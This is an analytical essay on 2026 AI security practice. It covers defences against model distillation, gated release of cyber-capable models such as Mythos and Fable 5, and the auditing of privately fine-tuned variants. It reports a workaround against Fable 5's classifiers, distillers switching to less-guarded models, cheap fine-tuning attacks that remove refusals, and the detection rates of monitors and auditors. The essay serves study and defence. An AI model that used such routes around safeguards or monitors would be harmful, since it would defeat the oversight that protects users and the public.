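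This approach depends on whether outputs can stay useful to readers while becoming less useful for training a student model. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that they can. They found that a 3-billion-parameter student trained on the summaries that commercial models return did about as well, after reinforcement learning, as a student trained on full traces. They conclude that any defence that leaves a reader with the substance of the reasoning will probably fail. A mathematician who asks for a proof and a distiller who wants to train a theorem-proving model need the same steps, so removing some of them harms both.

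This argument is strong where the student lacks the substance of an answer, but weaker where it mainly needs habits, such as checking a result or trying another method after a failure. A rewritten trace could leave out those habits without making the solution harder to follow. Testing PART after reinforcement learning would help settle the question, but nobody appears to have done so.

### Watermarks that a student inherits

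A watermark leaves the text as useful as before but helps the developer find out later who trained on it. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each position, and the teacher chooses tokens from the preferred half slightly more often. A student that imitates the teacher may pick up the same slight preference. If a suspected student writes n tokens and g of them are preferred, the developer can calculate

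z = (g − n/2) / (√n/2),

which measures how far the count lies from the half that chance would produce. Suppose that 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are preferred. Then z is 4, which would happen by chance only about once in 30,000 tests if the tokens were independent. No reader would notice the difference between 50% and 52%.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* adds a watermark to a model's outputs by rewriting them, then checks for it in a student model trained on those outputs. The researchers trained the student themselves, so they knew what data it had learned from. A test on a competitor's commercial model would be harder to interpret because the testers wouldn't know its training data, but it could be very useful. If Claude's outputs carried a watermark, a neutral body with the key could test Kimi or Qwen directly, without Anthropic's logs.

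A positive result would show that a model had learned from marked text, but not how the model's developer obtained that text. The mark might have come from public web pages or through an open-weight teacher. The company marking its outputs could get stronger evidence by giving suspicious accounts a separate mark that ordinary customers never receive, since text with that mark would be much less likely to reach the public web.

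The watermark also has to remain detectable. Javaheri and colleagues warn that methods based on subtle patterns in text are often brittle, and a student's style may change during reinforcement learning. Even a perfect watermark would identify copying only after it had happened, when the student's weights might already be online. The great advantage of watermarking is that marked text is as good as unmarked text, so a wrongly suspected customer loses nothing.

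### The joint advisory's recommendation

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts, without telling the users concerned, so that the companies behind the attempts gain less. They also recommended better detection and more sharing of intelligence. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want developers to alter responses to malicious requests they have identified with high confidence.

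Much depends on how high that confidence is. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 9,500 distillers and 9,900 honest customers. A stricter detector that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.01% will flag 6,000 distillers and only 99 honest customers, but the other 4,000 distillers will still receive normal answers. Real error rates would be the most useful thing a developer could publish about such a system, but none seems to have published them.

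The Next Web objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who unknowingly gets worse answers. Secret alteration is harsher than a ban in this respect, because a banned customer can appeal or go elsewhere. A programmer who receives subtly worse code may put it into a product. Proxy services make the problem worse because their accounts mix distillation with other people's requests. Anthropic found life-science researchers using a reseller in violation of its location rules, but giving them altered scientific answers would be an inappropriate penalty for that.

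Defenders of the idea can reply that it works because it is secret. Alibaba learned from bans that Anthropic had found its accounts, and it quickly moved to others. A distiller who notices nothing may keep paying for bad data. The developer can also choose an alteration that does little harm if its suspicion is wrong, such as rewriting the reasoning while leaving the answer alone. That is a persuasive response to the worry about wrongly suspected customers, provided the answer really is unchanged. But altering only the reasoning gives up most of the defence's effect against distillers who collect final answers and tool calls, which Kopiczko and colleagues found were enough to improve a student model considerably.

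Altering outputs would also harm research. People who test models send thousands of similar requests about one narrow subject, which resembles Anthropic's description of distillation traffic. If a developer secretly altered the replies, safety evaluators could find weaknesses that ordinary users never encounter, or miss ones they do. The Next Web notes that the agencies suggest informing legitimate researchers, but a developer can only inform those it knows about, which would probably exclude students and independent testers with ordinary accounts.

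Altering outputs also weakens customers' trust, which better detection cannot prevent. Once customers know that a developer alters some answers without saying so, they have reason to wonder whether a poor answer was altered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) acknowledges the broader problem that measures against abuse may also discourage legitimate uses of distillation, including authorised ones.

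### Distillers who check what they collect

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI weaken the case for their own recommendation by reporting that Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one. Such checks are easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often verify the final answer. Rewritten reasoning with a correct answer would pass that test, but the companies would soon notice gibberish or a sharp fall in the student model's score.

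*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to meet this objection by treating the defence as a game in which the distiller looks for tampering. Its method changes only a few influential parts of a trace and leaves the rest coherent, based on evidence that some sentences and tokens matter much more to the answer than others. This is a more realistic test than one that assumes distillers train on whatever they receive. However, the method addresses only detection, and a practical defence also has to deal with the problem of reinforcement learning.

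A defence can be worth having even if distillers detect it, because checking and discarding text costs money and a laboratory that distrusts its data may need to collect more. But collecting more data means sending more requests, so a developer could make each answer less useful for training and still see extraction attempts increase.

### What developers have confirmed using

Anthropic and OpenAI openly summarise or encrypt their models' reasoning, and Javaheri and colleagues count summaries as a defence of this general kind. Changing the text to damage a student model goes further. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was "developing" safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without worsening the service for legitimate customers, but it did not say that any were in use or explain how they worked.

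The closest thing to evidence of deployment is the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic published it by mistake in March 2026 when it included a debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The security company Trend Micro lists an anti-distillation feature among the contents. The feature adds fake tool definitions to the traffic between the program and Anthropic's servers, so that a competitor who records the traffic for training also collects the fake definitions.

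This differs from giving customers a worse answer, because they don't need to read those definitions to use the program. In a statement quoted in *Inside Claude Code*, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the leak and blamed human error but did not say whether the feature was active or had worked.

No developer appears to have confirmed using antidistillation sampling, harmful trace rewriting or inherited watermarks on a commercial model. Javaheri and colleagues consider antidistillation sampling impractical to deploy because settings that hurt the student model usually hurt the teacher too. The lack of confirmation is weaker evidence that the less noticeable methods are unused, because a developer that secretly alters its answers would lose much of the benefit by announcing it.

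## Cyber capabilities released to selected users

A developer that secretly alters its outputs has to guess which customers mean harm. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI instead checked who customers were before releasing their models' strongest cyber capabilities to them.

Such checks are attractive in cyber security because attackers and defenders want the same skill. Both look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider misuse a program. The program's owner wants to repair them, while an attacker wants to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of one. A safeguard based only on the request often can't distinguish between the two. Anthropic argued similarly in its September account of misuse that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work, so programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

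Three releases in 2026 divided access in different ways.

| Release | What the public got | What selected users got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Nothing | The model, for defensive work |
| Claude Fable 5, June | The model, with high-risk cyber requests diverted to a weaker one | Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | The model without its strongest cyber functions | Those functions, after approval |

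### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

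Anthropic gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits to scan their own code and open-source programs.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives as the criterion that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours suppliers whose software is widely used. A single hospital or town council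 would rarely qualify, even if it badly needed help, and would have to wait for its suppliers to fix the software it runs.

### Fable 5's safeguards

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 went to users who already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came with classifiers that detect requests about cyber security, biology, chemistry and distillation. When a classifier is triggered, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and more than 1,000 hours of testing had not found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

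On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built the safeguards needed to release Mythos-level capabilities generally. On 9 June it called Fable's safeguards robust enough for general release. These statements are consistent if Fable's safeguards are read as strong but imprecise, because Anthropic had said it needed safeguards that were both strong and precise. For Fable it chose strength, and deliberately blocked many requests that it thought were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the classifiers would still not reach anything dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and Fable's was much larger than any it had used before. The public therefore got a Mythos-level model for most purposes, but not for serious security work.

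### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive under export-control powers that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone.

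The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It said Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, and objected that recalling models on this basis would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. By 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) had added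 that, in one case, Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic tested whether this required a Mythos-level model and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test. If these findings are right, the published part of the incident gave nobody a capability they couldn't have obtained elsewhere.

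The test does not settle the main dispute, because Anthropic tested what the Amazon researchers had used the workaround for, while the government was concerned about how far it could go. Someone who finds a way past a safeguard may demonstrate it on only a few easy flaws. Anthropic gave no prompts or success rates for its comparison, and Amazon told Fox Business that it does not disclose the details of such discussions with governments. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that the Commerce Department's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Those testers had no commercial reason to defend Fable, so their view is significant if Anthropic has summarized it accurately.

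### How access returned

On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted a filter.

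Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after a 19-day absence.

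Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- breadth: how many different offensive tasks it unlocks
- ease of weaponisation: how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- discoverability: how easily other people can find the technique

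Capability gain applies Brammer's concept of counterfactual possession to a single flaw. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain. The standard is reasonable, but Anthropic proposed it while defending itself over this finding, and the two accounts conflict on the criterion of breadth.

The safeguards have since become less intrusive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. Both claims can be true if most of the earlier blocks were mistakes, as one would expect with a deliberately wide safety margin. But the number of blocks would also fall if some dangerous requests had started to get through.

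### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's approved users

OpenAI had planned something similar before Mythos existed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI said it was preparing a trusted-access programme for qualifying users who work on defence. Its models were improving quickly at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November.

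On 30 April 2026, OpenAI restricted a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security practitioner's site. TechCrunch noted at the time that OpenAI had recently criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it again separated stronger cyber functions from the general model and limited them to approved users. The release terms of Astra and Fable 5 are therefore more like each other than like those of Mythos Preview, whose non-cyber abilities were also unavailable to the public.

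The capability withheld from Astra's ordinary users is hard to measure. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cyber security test, and that a version called GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. The two laboratories' scores come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models. Measuring the withheld capability would also require a score for the public version of Astra, and there is none.

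### Verification by December 2026

Users no longer need to be members of Project Glasswing to access Mythos. On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its existing verification scheme into three tiers, each including the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Project Glasswing's members move to the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules as of early December.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
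|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A firm applying for the Red Team tier can cite a testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government.

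Under these rules, Anthropic checks applicants' identity and occupation but not their intentions, so it also keeps data from most participants for monitoring. It prohibits certain activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

The process can be quick for someone with a real name and a relevant job. One early applicant, who writes AppSec Santa, reports being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved in the afternoon under the earlier version of the scheme. Anthropic says high demand is now delaying Red Team reviews.

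Anthropic also gives people Mythos's results without letting them prompt the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a malicious user can steer a model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert cannot ask for an exploit. Claude Security, a product for business customers, runs Mythos over their code and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair. Customers can use it without joining the verification scheme.

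Releasing cyber capabilities only to selected users is a middle position between publishing an output and withholding it, and it should reduce misuse considerably but not eliminate it. An attacker can also use a description of a serious flaw, and even a patch indicates where the flaw was. The protection depends partly on customers scanning only their own code, which is hard to enforce for open-source software because anyone can copy it.

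### How much the restricted models add

Anthropic's own scores suggest that a user's permissions now matter more than the choice of model. On CVE Rediscovery, a test built from 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, and Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%. Anyone can use Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, so without them a publicly available model outperformed Mythos 5.1, the restricted Mythos model of the time. In an October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its most capable cyber model yet.

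Mythos 5.2 regained the lead on that test, beating Opus 5.5 by about 150 vulnerabilities. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says the two models are roughly on par in its other evaluations. The public models already have much of the skill, so unapproved customers mostly lack a version of Claude that will do the work.

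A result from an outside security firm is consistent with this, though Anthropic relayed it and did not name the firm. Of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found for the firm, one in six had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. At least one competitor's model or an earlier Claude could find each of the rest. The extra sixth is a modest improvement for a defender who wants to fix everything, but it may be very useful to an attacker, who needs only one unrepaired flaw.

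### Zhipu looks for weaker safeguards

Anthropic's September account includes a rare description of a company changing its approach while trying to extract a restricted cyber capability. Zhipu, which also ran an operation to collect Claude's reasoning, wanted to improve the cyber skills of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing it. Its researchers turned public datasets of vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges. They then needed a strong model to solve the challenges so that they could distil its solutions.

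Zhipu's employees tried Fable first, but Anthropic says that Fable's cyber safeguards degraded their attempts until they gave up. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and to the leading model of another American laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". The other laboratory's model solved the challenges, and Opus 4.6 mostly graded its answers.

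If Fable's safeguards worked as Anthropic describes, many of Zhipu's requests would have gone to Opus 4.8, and Zhipu would have paid Fable's price for a weaker model's answers. That would explain why Zhipu left without being banned. The safeguard would also have hindered distillation, much as antidistillation researchers hope altered text will, except that the user receives a notice.

The account is plausible. Anthropic could have seen the other model's answers when Zhipu sent them to Opus 4.6 for grading, so it did not need access to a competitor's logs. It also had little to gain from admitting that an extractor found one of its models easier to use. But it has an interest in showing that its newest safeguards work and that a competitor's are weaker, and it doesn't explain how it knows why Zhipu's employees switched. The evidence is strong if the employees stated their reasons in conversations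 with Claude, but if Anthropic inferred the reasons from the order of events, cost or convenience could explain the switch just as well.

The episode shows that a safeguard can make a determined organisation switch targets, but not that Zhipu gained less as a result. The benefit of diverting an extractor is the difference between what it would have learned from the model it wanted and what it learned from the substitute. Anthropic gives no figures for either amount, and does not report how many requests Zhipu sent to Fable, how many solutions it collected from the other laboratory or how much GLM 5.3 improved as a result. If the substitute was nearly as good at the challenges, Fable's safeguards did little more than delay Zhipu.

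Anthropic is also more likely to notice displacement than deterrence. Zhipu remained visible because it kept using Claude as a grader. Anthropic would see only a few odd requests from a company that tried Fable, failed and abandoned the project, or from one that moved entirely to another provider. If a company extracted cyber skills from Fable unnoticed, Anthropic would have no case to report. One episode from one developer isn't enough to establish which outcome is most common.

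Still, the switch to a less guarded model matters for how developers set safeguards. If a developer protects its newest model but leaves an older, capable one less guarded, extractors can use the older one instead. A competitor with weaker safeguards likewise gives them an alternative to every other developer's models. Anthropic's commitments to the government in June included working towards a shared security standard for frontier developers. The standard would be voluntary, but the Zhipu episode suggests it would have to cover every capable model on the market to stop extractors from switching.

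### Time to repair software

The strongest argument for selective release is that it gives the owners of important software time to repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. By early June, the first 50 or so partners had used their early access to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

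Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them. If partners found 10,000 flaws and could repair 1,000 a month, a 12-month head start would be long enough to repair them all, but a 6-month one would leave 4,000 open. Admitting more organisations helps only if they can also repair code, which is a reason to choose partners who own the software. Anthropic has also had Mythos write patches, and in August it offered $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source projects with security.

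After a supplier releases a patch, everyone who runs the program has to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Anthropic's misuse cases include criminals who rush to exploit newly patched flaws on machines that have not been updated. Selective access does little to protect the owners of those machines unless suppliers can update the machines quickly.

Defenders also need early access to each new model, because fixing everything that one model can find does not protect a program against the next. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1.

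Much cybercrime also does not require the strongest models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes attackers, ranging from a lone hacktivist to a state espionage operator, who used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Some completed break-ins within two or three hours. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which suggests that restricting the top models worked as intended, but that the models still available were good enough for these attackers. Jon Abbott, head of the security company ThreatAware, said of OpenAI's plans that basic protections remain the best defence as attacks get faster.

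### Excluded defenders and private decisions

When Fable 5 came out, Chris Boehm, a technology officer at the security company Zero Networks, raised the main objection to limiting access. He told Help Net Security that a capability only 200 organisations have "barely moves the needle for the industry", but that defenders could match attackers' speed if everybody could use it on their own code. Anthropic largely accepts the premise, writing in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

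Fable did not deliver what Boehm described when he welcomed it. Its classifiers blocked ambiguous requests, and Anthropic gives searching for vulnerabilities as an example. Claude Security and the Defense tier, which came later, address the objection better, and together they meet much of it for people who can pay and prove their identity. The Defense tier is open to individual researchers and has no default limit on numbers. The scheme is not available on the free plan or for customer-facing products that let people prompt the model directly.

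Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises another objection, arguing that selective access has given new power to the AI companies that decide who gets it. Security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. Anthropic's first partners included CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products in competition with companies that were not included.

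Anthropic has since published its criteria, which improves on a list of invited partners, and unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. But it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In June Anthropic told the government that decisions to block a model should follow a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Defenders who depend on Mythos could reasonably ask Anthropic for similar protection. The company suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind, but it still runs the scheme itself, with the government involved in the highest tier.

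Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the security industry after a single order in June suspended everyone's access to the models. Defenders who had rebuilt their work around Mythos lost access overnight, while attackers using other models were unaffected.

Selective release also creates a small number of very valuable accounts. A thief who takes over a verified account inherits its permissions and looks like a trusted professional, whereas one who takes over an ordinary account still faces the public safeguards. Criminals already steal access to AI models. In one case Anthropic investigated, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group took AI access keys while breaking into companies, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

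Anthropic has responded by making verified accounts harder to steal and easier to monitor. Red Team and Specialized customers must use company-controlled devices, carry out background checks, and turn off long-lived access keys in Anthropic's developer console. From 15 December, Defense customers may no longer use long-lived keys either. These precautions are sensible, but they conflict with Boehm's demand for wider access. Each organisation that Anthropic admits can repair more software, but also adds accounts that could be stolen. The smallest organisations, which have the most trouble getting access, are also likely to find the security rules hardest to meet.

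## Privately fine-tuned variants

Some approved users get a fine-tuned variant of the public model. Unlike switching off a classifier, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the variant may answer questions that the original refuses or do tasks that the original does badly. Developers make variants for themselves and for selected users, and customers make them through providers' fine-tuning services. In both cases, the public sees outputs from a model that behaves differently from the variant.

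### Variants that developers make

Developers use versions of their models without refusals, often called helpful-only models, for internal testing because asking a safeguarded model about chemical weapons mostly tests its refusals rather than its knowledge. Outsiders may read a helpful-only model's scores in a safety report, but they can't see its answers or check how the developer graded them.

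Governments also use privately fine-tuned variants. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said these models refuse less often when working with classified material. Tests of the public Claude are therefore weak evidence of how they respond.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). AppSec Santa dates the model's restriction to verified defenders about two weeks later. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4 to refuse less security work and to be able to do more of it, including analysing compiled software without the source code. Only the highest tiers of OpenAI's trusted-access programme can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, while ordinary members get existing models with looser safeguards. OpenAI may also limit uses it cannot monitor, such as those where it keeps no record of requests.

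The public may not know which variants exist. In its list of model retirements, OpenAI gives the replacement for a later cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber-Preview, as "the most capable cyber model available to you", which depends on the customer's permissions.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI first offered it to qualified businesses in the United States, and in September opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, buying a subscription is not enough to get access.

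GPT-Rosalind beat the public model, GPT-5.4, on only 6 of the 11 research tasks in LABBench2, with the largest gain in designing materials for molecular cloning. The two models may differ more in how often they refuse requests than in skill, but OpenAI doesn't report their refusal rates. GPT-Rosalind could also attract distillers, since Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmless answers transferred hazardous skill most when they came from the field closest to that skill.

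### Variants that customers make

A developer knows what it changed in its own variant of a model, but it has to find out what a customer changed in theirs. In early 2024, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warned that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Its researchers and their colleagues had compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service for less than $0.20.

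Fine-tuning on data that looks harmless has also weakened refusals, and *HyperSafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which the rate of harmful responses rose from under 5% to over 40%. This can happen to honest customers, so a provider can't treat weaker refusals as proof of bad intent.

A fine-tuned variant that stops refusing may not have gained a restricted capability. Most tests in this area measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, but a model can comply and still give a useless answer. The risk is greatest when the original model already has the dangerous capability and its refusals are the main protection.

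### What a provider can inspect

A provider can check the training data, the finished model and how the customer uses it. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for fine-tuning on Azure, its cloud service, described the first two checks. Azure scans the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

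A data filter usually checks one example at a time, so it can miss what a model will learn from all of them together. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran eight harmful training sets through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged nothing in most of them. The sets with the most flags contained material from a widely used public dataset. The filter flagged 10.75% of that dataset when it was tested separately, so an honest customer who trained on it could have had more data flagged than most of the attackers.

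Tests of the finished model can miss problems because it may behave well on standard questions and misbehave only under conditions the customer knows. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that if a test finds a problem, the provider may not know which training examples caused it or whether the customer will train the model again.

Such tests also raise false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. OpenAI replied that it had released an update to stop this happening again.

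A provider that monitors how a model is used after fine-tuning doesn't have to predict what a customer will ask. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) compared four monitors on variants of Llama 3.1 70B that had learned to answer disguised harmful requests. One was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state instead of its text. After the model reads a request, the probe uses the model's internal state at a chosen layer to calculate a score between 0 and 1, and the provider picks the score at which to block the request.

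The averages below give equal weight to each of the seven tests of disguised requests.

| Monitor | Average detection | Lowest on any test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | Almost 0% | 0% |
| A separate Claude model | 89.5% | 45.8% |
| The fine-tuned model checking its own input | 96.4% | 87.4% |
| Probe of internal state | 99.4% | 96.8% |

The fine-tuned model did well at checking itself, but a provider shouldn't rely on it, because a customer who controls the training data can train it to miss things. The probe misjudged at most 0.4% of test requests to each of the ordinary variants. But it was much weaker before Youstra and colleagues trained it on at least one type of disguise, and they did not test it against attackers who adapted to it. Monitoring also requires the provider to process each request, which may be why OpenAI restricts unmonitored use of its cyber variants.

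### Automated auditors

Egler and colleagues combined the first two checks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it to audit the fine-tuning job. It could question both models, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, adapt that benchmark to what it had found in the data, and write code. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

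The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models using eight published attacks and five harmless datasets. With each set of tools, they audited every variant 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful variants and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows how often the auditor detected the harmful variants at three false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
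| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits and a senior auditor, with data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The main result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false alarm rate, is fragile because 1% of 100 harmless audits is a single audit. Allowing that one false alarm raises detection from about 10 audits in 160 to about 90. The harmless audits also covered only five variants, far too few to represent everything that customers train. The senior auditor, which reviewed ten earlier audits before doing its own investigation, looks like a safer choice because it caught almost half the harmful cases with no false alarms.

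An audit cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average. But that price is for an auditor that could only read the training data and question both models, and it detected 20.3% at the 1% rate. Ten such audits would cost about $10 before the senior auditor started work, which is still a small part of the total cost.

At the headline rates, a provider with 10 malicious jobs among 10,000 would catch five or six of them and flag about 100 honest customers. Staff could review that many cases by hand, but the missed jobs are a harder problem. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, someone who submitted one job from each of three accounts would have an 82% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts would not be fully independent, but the fraudulent account networks Anthropic described suggest extra accounts are easy to obtain.

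Some of the false alarms were understandable. One variant, trained on a language with little written material, sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent. Egler and colleagues had labelled it harmless because of its training data, but the auditor was reacting to a real change in the model. A provider would have to decide whether to block a customer whose fine-tuning had accidentally made a model less safe.

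The researchers chose Sonnet 4 over the stronger Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to engage with some of the material. A helpful-only model might have been a better auditor. Restricting a capability can therefore hinder the people who check for its misuse, unless the developer gives them a variant that doesn't refuse the material.

### Newer ways to examine a variant

An auditor could also ask the variant what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes a variant describe its own behaviour. A provider needs only one add-on per base model, which it can use on many customers' variants.

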